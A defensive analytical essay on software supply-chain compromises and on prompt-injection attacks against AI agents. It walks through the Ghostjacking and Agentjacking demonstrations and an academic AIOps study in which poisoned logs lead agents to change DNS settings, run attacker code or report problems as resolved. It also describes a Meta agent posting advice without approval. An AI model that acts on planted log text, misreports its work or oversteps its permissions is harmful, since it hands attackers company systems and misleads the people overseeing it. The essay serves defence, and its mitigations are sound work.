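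Automation helped spread the malicious release. BoostSecurity reports that a bot at Homebrew, which distributes software for Mac and Linux, proposed adopting version 0.69.4 at 18:05. The release passed automated tests on six platforms, and Homebrew accepted it an hour and a half later without human review. The Trivy maintainers dispute part of this account, as their advisory lists the official Homebrew version as unaffected. BoostSecurity had not finished its investigation.

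### What the attackers took, and what followed

About the first half of the altered 204-line script in trivy-action stole secrets, and the rest ran the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected. The malicious code searched the memory of the build process and more than 50 places on the disk for cloud keys, database passwords, publishing tokens and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that looked like Aqua's own with two letters swapped. If this failed, it could publish the encrypted bundle from the victim's GitHub account.

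A scanner needs to read the code it examines, but it rarely needs the key to the company's cloud account. Trivy could reach such keys because many companies ran it in the same place as the steps that used them. Programs on GitHub's own build machines can also get administrator rights without a password, and the malicious code used those rights to read other programs' memory.

The best-documented victim is the European Commission. *European Commission cloud breach* (2026), a report by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, concludes with high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy. The Commission was running a compromised version that had arrived "through normal software update channels". On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts, which gave them management rights over other Commission accounts. They used it the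 same day to look for more secrets, then attached a new key to an existing user to avoid detection.

The Commission's security team received its first alerts on 24 March, five days later. On 28 March the extortion group ShinyHunters published about 91.7 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and the text of some messages. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, 42 of them inside the Commission and at least 29 at other EU bodies. CERT-EU found no sign that the attackers had moved into the other accounts, although the key would have allowed it.

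The stolen credentials also let the attackers tamper with other software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a software library that connects applications to language models, appeared on 24 March and remained available for about 40 minutes. The company believes the attackers got in through the copy of Trivy in its security checks. Some AI agent frameworks fetch LiteLLM automatically, so an organisation could have installed the malicious code without having heard of either product.

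Aqua's report describes a further consequence, a worm named CanisterWorm that used stolen publishing tokens to spread through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. On 3 April, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) cited an estimate from the security company Mandiant that the wider campaign had affected more than 1,000 environments at online software services.

### Which defence would have stopped which failure

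| Defence | CrowdStrike's faulty file | Trivy's altered versions |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Would have confined the crashes to the first group | Unlikely to help, because the scans looked normal |
| Pinning to an exact version | Only if it covered the rule files as well as the sensor | Yes, if it also covered everything the component fetched |
| Signed releases | No, because CrowdStrike really had sent the file | Could expose the moved tags, but not version 0.69.4 |
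| Limited secrets | No | Would have let the code run but left it little to steal |

Staging depends on somebody noticing the harm in the first group. A crash is easy to notice because the computer goes offline at once, but a build whose secrets have been stolen finishes as usual. A delay works better against hidden theft, because it gives other people time to find it. Aqua's commercial product takes in new versions of the free scanner late and only after a security review, and it never included 0.69.4. A company that waited a week before installing any new release would also have avoided that version and both bad versions of LiteLLM. But a delay would not have protected against the moved tags, because their version numbers were old.

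Version pinning does protect against moved tags. The customer specifies a fingerprint, a long number calculated from the exact contents of the code, instead of a label. Changed code has a different fingerprint, so the pinned build keeps using the original. The one gap was that versions of trivy-action from before 9 April 2025 fetched setup-trivy by its tag, so a customer who had pinned one of them would still have received malicious code if the build ran during those four hours. Pinning also delays fixes, so somebody has to review new versions and update the pin.

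CrowdStrike's customers faced a similar gap. A customer that stayed on sensor version 7.11 would still have received the faulty file, because the rules arrived separately from sensor updates.

A digital signature lets users check where a file came from and whether it has changed since it was signed, but not whether it is safe. The signer uses a private key to produce a code that matches only that file, and anyone with the corresponding public key can check the code against the file. Users who follow Trivy's *Signature Verification* instructions check that the project's own release process built the file.

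The attackers used that same process to publish Trivy 0.69.4. GitHub's advisory lists a signature entry among the malicious files for that version, which suggests that the process also signed it. Someone with a compromised signer's rights can obtain a valid signature for anything. The advisory therefore tells users to check the signing time of older versions as well, since a signature from 1 March predates the attack of 19 March.

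Signatures help more when attackers go around the normal process. GitHub had signed many of the original changes behind the trivy-action tags, but the attackers' replacements were unsigned, so a build system that required signatures could have rejected the new code. The images the attackers uploaded directly to Docker Hub also had no matching release on GitHub.

*Security briefing* (Morin, 2026) describes a later attack that signature checks did not catch. In August 2026 a worm called ChainDrop altered more than 400 packages in under four hours. Its operators had a maintainer's account, so the malicious releases came with valid provenance, a signed record of where and how software was built. Researchers have not linked ChainDrop to the group behind the Trivy attack.

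Limiting the secrets a scanner can reach reduces the damage even if nobody recognises the attack. A company can run the scanner in a job that has the code but no keys, and publish from a separate job that holds the keys and doesn't run the scanner. Malicious code in the first job could then steal the company's source code, which may be serious, but couldn't take control of its cloud account. CERT-EU recommends restricting build systems to the minimum permissions they need. Moving security products out of the Windows kernel applies the same principle to operating-system privileges.

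### Remote changes to an AI agent

The vendor of an AI security agent may be able to change at least three parts of it remotely: the model, the instructions and the tools. The vendor could change any of them without the customer installing anything, particularly if the agent runs on the vendor's servers.

Suppose the hypothetical company's agent has instructions to treat an account as abandoned after 12 months without a sign-in, and in October the vendor shortens this to six months. The agent would now correctly treat the departed clerk's account, unused for seven months, as abandoned. But it would also treat the year-end account, last used in January, as abandoned, and if it had the right to disable accounts, it would disable both. The software version would not have changed, and the vendor could truthfully describe the change as configuration rather than code.

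A staged rollout might miss this, because the harm would not appear until the following January. Rare errors are also harder to catch than CrowdStrike's fault, which a test on one computer would have revealed. If a new model makes a serious mistake in one case out of 1,000, a trial of 100 cases has about a 10% chance of revealing it, and the vendor would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance.

Running the old and new versions of the agent on the same saved cases, without letting either change anything, and having a person examine every difference would be more useful. The cases should cover a full year. Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* reports that, in Perception's vulnerability shielding, an agent simulates the effects of a proposed restriction on 90 days of real activity, so a simulation in October would not include a job that last ran in January.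 Administrators approve each preventive restriction and can exclude devices or reverse a decision, although Defender can act on its own during an attack. The customer needs similar controls over the changes the vendor makes to the agent itself.

A deployer has different amounts of control over the three parts. Instructions are text, so the deployer can ask to compare the old and new wording. The model is harder to check, because the deployer cannot calculate the fingerprint of a model on somebody else's servers, and a name such as "latest" can be reassigned to a different model, like a movable tag. The deployer depends on the vendor's promise to keep a dated version unchanged, and can test that promise only by running the same cases regularly and looking for unexpected changes in the answers.

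Tools are easiest to control if the deployer's own systems grant the access rights. The vendor can add a tool for disconnecting computers, but it will not work until the deployer gives the agent permission to disconnect them. The deployer loses this protection if it grants broad rights at the start to save time later.

Before a change takes effect, a deployer would need to know:

- which of the three parts will change, with the exact version or wording
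- what new data or access rights the agent will need
- what the vendor tested, and on how many cases
- how long the old version will remain available.

The notice should also reach named people by a route that an attacker inside the vendor's systems cannot easily block. InfoQ's *Trivy supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers deleted earlier discussions of the breach and flooded others with spam. Aqua had no list of Trivy's users, so it could not contact them all directly. In *Trivy Act IV*, a critical account on a personal blog, Robert complains that really useful detail came only 13 days after the attack. A company that sells an agent knows who its customers are, so it has less excuse for delay.

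The deployer should be able to postpone a change, keep the current version for a stated period and return to an earlier one. It should also be able to accept a safer model while declining a new tool, which is possible only if the vendor releases them separately. However, separate releases give the deployer more channels to watch. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) describes how Microsoft began sending sensor updates separately from the monthly Windows updates. A company that holds back the monthly update can no longer assume it has also held back the sensor update.

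The vendor can reasonably object that it will want to correct every customer's agent within the hour if attackers discover a sentence that makes the agent hand over its data. One workable compromise would let the vendor withdraw a tool or tighten a restriction immediately, but require the deployer's consent to add a tool or loosen a restriction. Withdrawing a tool during an attack could still leave the deployer without a defence it was relying on.

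Consent also protects the company when someone takes over the vendor's release process, because the update would need a second key that the vendor does not hold. But the person who approves the update may not recognise a malicious instruction. Aviatrix, a security vendor summarising other reports, describes two altered versions of a Trivy extension for a code editor, uploaded on 27 and 28 February 2026, with hidden instructions in ordinary language meant to make developers' AI coding tools collect data. The source is weak, but the method is plausible and needs very little conventional malicious code. If other customers install the update sooner, a waiting period would give them a chance to notice such text first.

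If the agent is compromised, the company should cancel all its old credentials before issuing new ones, even though the agent will stop working in the meantime. Trivy's maintainers replaced theirs over several days, which may have let the attackers obtain the new ones.

The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, accepted an interruption of this kind. Its *Trivy Security Incident* reports that the foundation disabled every outside build component it had allowed on the basis of GitHub's "verified creator" label, knowing that some builds might fail. The foundation's projects could wait for their builds, but a company that relies on an agent to check payments before Thursday cannot refuse an update it distrusts unless it has another way to check them.

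## Attackers' text in security logs: the Ghostjacking demonstrations

An organisation cannot stop strangers from sending text to its public systems, and its security tools deliberately keep much of that text. A firewall records the requests it blocks so that an analyst can see what the sender tried. An application usually records the input that made it fail, and a sign-in page records the username used in each failed attempt. An AI security agent has to read these records to investigate an attack, so some of its evidence is text the attacker wrote.

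Attackers abused logs long before AI agents existed. In log injection, they enter text that forges or cuts short log entries, usually to hide what they have done. Programmers can prevent this by forcing every entry into a strict format. A strict format does not stop prompt injection, because a correctly formatted entry can still contain a planted instruction.

Tenet Security, a start-up that sells protection against rogue agents, demonstrated such attacks in 2026 under the name Ghostjacking. Academic researchers had already tested a similar attack in 180 trials. Both teams got agents to make harmful changes, but neither tested a dedicated AI security agent.

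### From a blocked request to a hijacked domain

Three Tenet researchers presented Ghostjacking on 9 August 2026 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Their main demonstration used Cloudflare, whose network carries about a fifth of all web traffic and whose firewall filters requests to its customers' websites. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes the sequence:

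1. The attacker sends the website a request that the firewall is sure to block, with instructions hidden in it.
2. The firewall blocks the request, and Cloudflare logs it word for word.
3. An analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked request, and the agent reads the log.
4. The agent follows the planted text and changes the company's DNS settings, which tell browsers and mail systems which servers to contact.
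5. The agent reports the problem as resolved.

The attacker can then receive the company's web traffic and email. The firewall worked correctly throughout and, as Tenet puts it, "that block is what carries the attack in".

The agent in this demonstration was Cursor, a coding agent. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, Cursor had two connections to Cloudflare, one for reading data and one that could also change settings. Both used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. The analyst's request to review blocked traffic needed only the connection for reading data.

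Datadog collects logs and measurements from customers' systems, and it issues a key that lets a web page send in reports from visitors' browsers. Companies routinely leave this key visible in the page, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of them online. An attacker can use one to submit a false urgent alert. In the Datadog demonstration, an engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to check for errors. It read the alert and ran the attacker's command, which stole cloud credentials.

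Conventional security software is unlikely to notice either attack, because the agent uses permissions that the company gave it. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) adds that attackers can leave backdoors in the agent's settings, memory and tools. A company that only restores its DNS records may therefore still have a compromised agent.

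### How much nine in ten proves

Tenet reports that the Cloudflare attack worked in nine of ten attempts against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 99.7%.

Even the bottom of that range would be bad for a defender, because an attacker can easily try again. At 55%, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 91% of the time.

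The interval accounts only for chance, not for Tenet's choice of model, permissions and planted text. Tenet has a product to sell, which gives it a reason to choose a combination that produces a striking result. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026), a page by another security vendor, describes all the reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled laboratory tests. The figure is good evidence that the attack can work reliably in one setup, but weak evidence of how often it would work in others.

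Infosecurity Magazine's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable also needs care, because it probably comes from the magazine's figures for how many of them use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). A Cloudflare customer is open to this attack only if it has an agent that reads the firewall's logs and can change its settings. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. Six is just over 1% of that list, although Tenet may not have found every such setup.

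### False evidence works better than orders

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic academic study of agents for AIOps, or AI for IT operations. These agents read telemetry to find the cause of a fault, then propose or carry out a repair. The simulated attacker had no inside knowledge or privileged access. An automated tool explored the target's public pages and sent malformed requests to every input it found, so that some of the attacker's text might end up in the telemetry. On one test application, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry records containing that text.

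In the main experiment, an alert started the agent whenever the application returned more than 100 errors in a minute, so the attacker could use the same requests to plant the text and start the agent.

For comparison, the researchers also ran ten standard prompt injections in the setup that had been easiest to attack in their main results. None worked, and in just over half the runs the agent recognised the text as malicious. Their own attack gave a false explanation of the fault and a repair that seemed to fit, without ordering the agent to abandon its task. The agent went on trying to find and fix the cause, and chose the attacker's repair. The repairs were to install software from a source the attacker controlled, return to an old version with known weaknesses, or weaken a security setting.

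The team combined three applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and the three harmful repairs, and ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in about 90% of runs.

| What the researchers varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |

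Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's aim. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, which is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%.

The hotel application resisted the attacks best because the attacker could get text only into records of web addresses, where URL encoding garbled it. The choice between the two agent designs made very little difference. These results suggest that a company can gain more by controlling which text reaches the agent than by changing how the agent reasons.

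GPT-4.1 resisted more often than the older GPT-4o, so newer models may do better still. Tenet's result with a 2026 model suggests that the weakness remains, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Pasquini and colleagues published a later version of their study at USENIX Security 2026. They expect the attack to work on agents in security operations centres, which process logs in much the same way, but left testing this to future research. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026) still relies on their study for its warning that an adversary can write to telemetry.

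### When one agent's conclusion becomes another's evidence

Tenet's third target was Sentry, a service that collects error reports from applications. An application sends its reports to an address called a DSN, which is public by design because the code in a visitor's browser needs it. Anyone who copies the address can submit a false report.

Tenet had already exploited this in June 2026, in an attack it called Agentjacking. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors in Sentry, and the agent fetches the attacker's false report along with the real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that the attacker's text arrives in the same format as Sentry's own guidance. The agent then runs the attacker's code with all the developer's permissions. The article reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time and that telling the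 agent to ignore untrusted data did not help.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on the false errors "in controlled testing". According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026), Tenet got its test code to run through the coding assistants of over 100 businesses, one of them a technology firm in the Fortune 100, so the test was less confined than "controlled testing" suggests. The June test is therefore better evidence that companies' agents are exposed in ordinary use than the nine-in-ten figure is, although both come from the same vendor.

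The August demonstration added Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. Seer reads the false report and writes an analysis that presents the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor receives that analysis and runs the attacker's code. Cursor might have had some reason to doubt an anonymous error report, but the analysis arrives under Sentry's name and no longer shows that a stranger wrote the recommendation.

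If a company adds a second AI agent to review the first one's proposals, an attacker has to deceive both, but the same text may do that. Suppose planted texts deceive the first agent 90% of the time and a more careful reviewer 50% of the time. If their errors were independent, the attack would get past both 45% of the time. But if the reviewer reads the same log entry, most texts that deceive it may also deceive the first agent, and the rate could be as high as 50%. At 50%, the first agent adds no protection beyond the reviewer's. A reviewer that reads only the first agent's summary may do even worse, because the summary no longer shows where the claim came from.

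An attacker who knows which commercial model a company uses as its reviewer can also practise on a copy. Tenet had one AI session develop an attack against another, and each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept.

The review is more independent if it relies on data the attacker cannot write. Before a DNS change, for example, the reviewer could check the proposed new address against the company's list of its own servers, without seeing the log entry or the first agent's argument. A simple program could do this, and planted text would not change the result.

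### What the platforms changed

Tenet told Sentry about Agentjacking on 3 June, and Sentry responded by adding a content filter, SC Media reported. Callahan writes in *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* that Sentry declined to fix the root cause. Tenet also reported the Ghostjacking findings to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June. Tenet says everything fixable was fixed before the talk, but neither SC Media nor Infosecurity Magazine describes a specific change by Cloudflare or Datadog. Tenet had also found a separate flaw in Anthropic's Claude Desktop application that let a malicious document send data out through the program's network restrictions, and Anthropic patched it.

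Tenet reports that the three platforms acknowledge they cannot close the gap on their side. They are largely right, since a firewall would be worse if it didn't record what it blocked, and Cloudflare cannot control which permissions a customer gives an agent. The platforms could still mark which parts of a record came from outsiders and keep those parts from looking like the platform's own guidance. A model might ignore the marks, but a program between the platform and the model could use them. Customers would still have to do most of the work.

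### Cleaning the log fields

A content filter looks for text that seems hostile, and has to recognise it in every form an attacker might choose. In the academic study, the false diagnoses consistently got past three detectors, including products from Microsoft and Meta, probably because the diagnoses read like ordinary technical advice.

Pasquini and colleagues propose AIOpsShield, a defence that does not need to judge the text. It relies on each application writing its logs in a limited number of patterns. Before the agent starts work, the tool sends a unique marker word into every public input and searches the telemetry for it. An attacker could also put text anywhere the marker appears. A language model then writes a template for each affected type of record and labels the fields that outsiders control.

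When it runs, the tool replaces the text in those fields with a neutral name such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one user failed to sign in 40 times. Human investigators can open the original log. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the tool in place, none succeeded.

The defence fails if the setup misses an input, a record has no regular structure, or a template contains an error, so the researchers advise checking the templates by hand. It also does not protect against text that reaches the agent by another route, such as a corrupted tool. A new version of the application may write new kinds of records, so the company would have to repeat the setup after updates.

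The researchers found almost no loss of usefulness, but they measured it on IT faults. A server that has run out of memory has the same problem whatever its visitors typed. In a security investigation, the visitor's text may be the evidence, showing which weakness an attacker was testing or whose account he was trying to enter. In the hypothetical company, an agent that sees only "User#12" would not know that somebody was guessing the departed clerk's password.

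The company could recover some of this information with a program that checks each username against the staff directory and passes on only exact matches. If an attacker entered a sentence as a username, it would not match and the agent would never see it. This works only for lists that outsiders cannot add to, so a shop whose customers choose their own account names would need to pass on account numbers instead. For the text of the attack itself, the program could report a category, such as "attempted database query", and leave the original text for a person to read. The agent would then be less useful against new attacks, which do not fit the existing categories.

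### Separating reading from acting

In the Cloudflare demonstration, removing one connection would have prevented the takeover. IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) recommends read-only access for agents that read logs, separate identities for them with the least privilege they need, and human approval for high-impact changes. These limits slow the response to an attack. If an intruder signs in to the clerk's account at three in the morning, a read-only agent can raise the alarm, but the account stays open until somebody responds.

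A company can keep some automation by using one component to read the logs and another to act. The separation has to limit the text that passes between them as well as their access rights. Seer and Cursor were separate agents, but the attack worked because Seer passed the attacker's recommendation to Cursor in ordinary language. It would be safer for the log-reading component to fill in a form with an account number, a type of finding from a fixed list and a reference to the log entry, and for the acting component to receive only that form.

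Planted text could still make the reader fill in the form falsely, for example by reporting a healthy account as stolen. But the attacker can now cause only what the form can express. If it has no field for a server address, nobody can use it to redirect the company's email. However, the company loses findings that do not fit the form. The case of the clerk's account involved four systems and took several sentences to explain, so a fixed list might have no entry for it. A person would have to handle such findings.

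Dividing the work into stages also makes errors easier to trace. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system that split fault diagnosis into four logged stages. Its users could see which stage had gone wrong and rerun the process from that stage with a correction.

The academic study exposed a weakness in human approval. The agents often added true details to the attacker's false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the server software, which was not in the planted text. These details made the diagnosis look more credible than anything the attacker could have written from outside. Approvers therefore need to see the log entry behind a recommendation, with the outsider's text clearly marked. Reading it takes longer than clicking "approve", so the company will have to limit how many decisions it sends to people.

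### Checking each action against a fixed policy

A policy check outside the model evaluates the agent's proposed action, regardless of the reason for it. For DNS, the company could allow records to point only to addresses on its own list of servers. The Cloudflare attack would then fail even if the agent were completely deceived, but the check would also block a legitimate move to a new server until somebody added its address to the list.

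Tenet's free tool, agent-jackstop, applies some rules of this kind to Cursor and Claude Code. It blocks outgoing network connections by default, asks a person to approve every command and prevents programs started by the agent from reading credentials. It also instructs the agent to treat the output of its tools as untrusted. That rule is only more text in the model's input, however, and Tenet found in tests in June that such instructions did not help.

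Blocking outgoing connections would have stopped the Datadog attack, in which the agent had to download a malicious program. It would probably not have stopped the DNS change, which went through Cloudflare's own interface, because an agent that reviews Cloudflare's logs needs permission to contact Cloudflare. The block also prevents an agent from looking up a suspicious address on an outside service or downloading a fix, unless the company lists each permitted destination.

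A stricter policy would withdraw the agent's right to make changes as soon as it read any text from an outsider. This suits an agent that rarely reads such text, but a security agent reads it in almost every investigation, so the policy would in effect make it read-only. Applying the rule to cleaned records is more practical, because the agent can still make changes as long as it has seen only the neutral names.

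*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a stricter system for cloud engineering that combines separate identities, limited rights and isolation. In its evaluation, every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of retries. A logged failure is a good result for a routine deployment, which an engineer can finish in the morning, but it is less satisfactory when the unfinished task was to shut out an intruder.

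Like any reference monitor, a fixed policy checks only whether an action is permitted, so planted evidence could still lead the agent to disable the account used to close the books. The company could exempt its most important accounts and let the agent disable only five others per hour without approval. This would prevent planted text from leading the agent to disable four hundred accounts in a morning. But if an intruder really had taken over 50 accounts, the agent would need at least nine hours to disable them all without approval.

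## Misuse by people with legitimate access: NSA searches and shared company agents

A fixed policy can block actions that nobody is allowed to take, but it does little to stop an employee from using legitimate access for private ends. In a well-documented precedent that involved no AI agent, some staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used surveillance systems to look up people they were dating. Most of this evidence comes from government inspectors, so it is strong on the cases they found, although parts of it remain secret. Evidence about company agents is thinner. The main incident, at Meta in 2026, appears to have been an accident and is known largely from one journalist's account of internal documents.

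### Twelve cases in ten years

In August 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked about deliberate misuse of the NSA's surveillance powers. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013), the agency's internal watchdog, replied in September, listing 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003. At least seven of them involved a spouse, partner or former partner. In another, a service member searched a country's telephone numbers to help learn its language.

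| How the misuse came to light | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraph (lie-detector) test or the person's own admission | 5 | A man admitted in 2011 that he had looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 |
| Review of search logs | 4 | A man searched for six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and reviewers noticed four days later |
| Report from an internal compliance office | 1 | A man searched repeatedly for his girlfriend's number in 2005 and 2006 |
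| Complaint from a woman who suspected surveillance | 1 | A man had targeted nine foreign women's numbers over about five years |
| Not stated | 1 | An employee targeted three foreign women between 2001 and 2003 |

In half the cases, the NSA learned of the misuse from a confession, a polygraph or a complaint rather than from a check on the searches themselves. Log reviews exposed four cases, all from 2005 to 2009, each in the year it happened. The letter does not report that log reviews exposed any of the five cases that began before 2005. Reviews may have improved over the decade, but 12 cases are too few to be sure.

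The 12 known cases are also a poor guide to how much misuse there was. If the NSA's methods exposed half of it, the true number would be 24, and if they exposed a tenth, 120. The confessions can't be used to estimate that share, because a case that reviewers find first never becomes a confession. News Sniffer's *NSA employee spied on nine women without detection, internal file shows*, a saved copy of a Guardian article, quotes testimony to senators that the total was "essentially, one per year", but this is only the rate at which cases were detected. The article raises the possibility of many more that managers never uncovered.

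The sanctions were mostly light. Seven of the 12 people resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. Two service members lost rank and half their pay for two months, two civilians received reprimands (one with a ten-day suspension), and one service member lost access to the systems. Investigators or lawyers referred at least six cases to the Department of Justice, but the letter mentions no prosecution.

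One control did work in the 2004 case. The man also searched for his own home number, and the system refused because the search concerned a "US person", a legal category made up mostly of citizens and permanent residents. His girlfriend was a foreign national, so this control did not block the search for her number. A program can check whether a number is recorded as belonging to a US person, but not why somebody is searching for a foreigner's number.

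### The reforms after Snowden

The NSA announced its best-known reforms in response to a different kind of insider, Edward Snowden. Snowden, a contract system administrator in Hawaii, copied about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013 and gave many to journalists. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told a House committee in June 2013 that the NSA had at least 1,000 system administrators, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). He blamed the leak on too many people having access.

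NSA director Keith Alexander's remedy would let an administrator access or move key information only with another administrator present, and would keep server rooms locked to anyone who came alone, according to a description quoted in Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*. Alexander expected this to take time because some 15,000 sites needed fixing. He also planned to eliminate about 90% of the administrators and automate their work, as ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* reported.

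These measures would probably have prevented none of the 12 cases, because someone with legitimate access can search for a girlfriend's telephone number without entering a server room.

Later inspections also found that the NSA had only partly carried out its post-Snowden measures. Between January and July 2016, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined seven of the 40 measures and judged two effective, two partly complete and three ineffective. Two-person access to data centres was one of the partly complete measures, and inspectors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA had not known how many people held privileged access before the leak. It made some of them reapply, reported the new count as a reduction, and then let the number climb steadily. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) says the agency cut its number of administrators. That may be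 true, but the inspectors found no reduction in privileged users as a whole. The NSA said it had made extensive progress in a short time.

The NSA's own inspector general repeatedly criticised the agency over the two-person rule. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reported that the agency had not properly implemented the rule for data centres and equipment rooms. *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) reported the same finding more than eight years after Alexander's announcement. These findings are evidence that the rule is hard to apply at thousands of sites, but they don't show whether it works once in place.

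The NSA also planned a control more relevant to personal searches, a program that would check a search before it ran and warn the analyst if it seemed to break the rules. Defense One's *The NSA Is Behind Schedule on Surveillance-Abuse Controls* (2019) reported that the deadline had slipped from December 2017, with a prototype now due by December 2020. The Washington Times (February 2022) quoted the inspector general as saying that the agency still had not finished the program.

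POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes NSA analysts breaking the rules on searches. One analyst ran daily searches for several weeks before discovering that the agency's general counsel had never approved them. Another searched outside the approved dates, and an auditor noticed afterwards. Analysts also continued to run searches for personal reasons. In later incidents, one looked up two people met through a dating service, and two looked up a foreigner who was thinking of renting a property they owned.

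### An employee with few rights and an agent with many

The NSA's analysts misused systems they already had access to. An employee who uses a shared company agent may not need such access, because an agent that answers with its own permissions instead of the employee's can reveal data the employee isn't allowed to see. This problem, known as the "confused deputy", can arise even when the employee asks an ordinary question.

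Suppose a purchasing assistant at the hypothetical company asks who can approve a payment above £50,000. The agent can read four sources, but he can read only three of them.

| Source | Agent may read | Assistant may read | Answer may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | yes | yes | yes |
| Purchasing workflow | yes | yes | yes |
| Access-rights system | yes | no | no |
| Security logs | yes | no | no |
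| Supplier contracts | no | yes | no |

The answer should draw only on the sources that both may read. The assistant would learn that the finance manager approves payments, because the workflow shows her role and the directory shows her name. He would not learn that her deputy can both raise and approve an order, because that appears only in the access-rights system.

The restriction in the last row of the table protects the company from the opposite risk, that the agent misuses the assistant's access. If the agent had all the assistant's rights while working for him, an instruction planted in a document it read could make it open the supplier contracts.

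The company has to apply the limit before the agent reads anything. If the company lets the agent read the access-rights system and then tells it to keep the contents secret, the information is already in the model's input, and a persistent employee may get the agent to reveal it. An access token that covers only the shared rights avoids this.

A ready-made picture of the organisation, such as the one behind Microsoft's Perception, complicates the rule because it contains conclusions as well as records. For example, the conclusion that a departed clerk's account can still change the payment file draws on both the directory and the access-rights system. Only someone who may read both should see it, so each conclusion must be stored with a list of its sources. In a group chat, the agent should use only information that everyone who can read the reply may see, not just the person asking.

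Many investigations have no obvious requester. When somebody signs in to the clerk's account at three in the morning, an alert starts the agent, so no employee's rights limit the agent's. The company could instead set a scope for each type of alert. For a suspicious sign-in, the agent might be allowed to see the affected account's logs and access rights, but not payroll. The findings would then go to a named investigator, and the system would apply the intersection rule when she opened them.

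This leaves a loophole for insiders. An employee who wants information about a colleague could deliberately fail to sign in to her account several times, wait for the agent to investigate, and read the result. He could also schedule a task to run overnight under the agent's name. The system should treat whoever schedules a task as its requester, and should prevent anyone who triggers an alert from opening the resulting case.

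### The exposure at Meta

The intersection rule would not have prevented the incident at Meta in March 2026, which The Information reconstructed from internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to the open-source agent OpenClaw, to analyse it. The agent posted its advice there without the engineer's approval. Sensitive company and user data ended up visible to employees not authorised to see it.

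SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the agent's faulty guidance led an engineer to expose the data. The exposure lasted about two hours and set off a "Sev 1" alert, Meta's label for a serious incident. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, gives the same duration and severity. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled" and that nothing leaked outside the company.

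The agent exceeded its authority when it posted, but a post does not change anyone's access. According to SecurityBrief, a person with legitimate rights made the damaging change after following the wrong advice. Requiring approval before posting might have caught the mistake, if the engineer had recognised it. A check on the change itself would have been more dependable. For example, a program could hold any change that opened user data to a large new group of employees until a second engineer approved it.

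Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone intended the exposure. Accidents and misuse require different investigations. After an accident, the company looks for the change that widened access, and the people involved can usually explain it without much fear. Misuse can occur even when permissions are set correctly, and the person who knows what happened has a reason to hide it. Accidents are therefore more likely to become known, which may make misuse look rarer than it is.

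Accidental exposure can also create an opportunity for misuse. An employee who came across the exposed data at Meta did nothing wrong unless they went on to misuse it, for example by searching it for a former partner. Only a record of who opened what during those two hours could show whether anyone did.

### Safeguards for searches about people

The intersection rule changes little for employees who already have broad access rights, such as the company's own security analysts. They are in a similar position to NSA staff, and the company needs controls on what they ask the agent.

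A company could require a stated purpose for every search, but people can invent one. The explanations given in two NSA cases could have served as stated purposes. The employee who had her boyfriend's calls collected told investigators that she routinely checked numbers from social settings to avoid "shady characters". The man who searched for his girlfriend in 2005 and 2006 claimed to be ruling out security problems.

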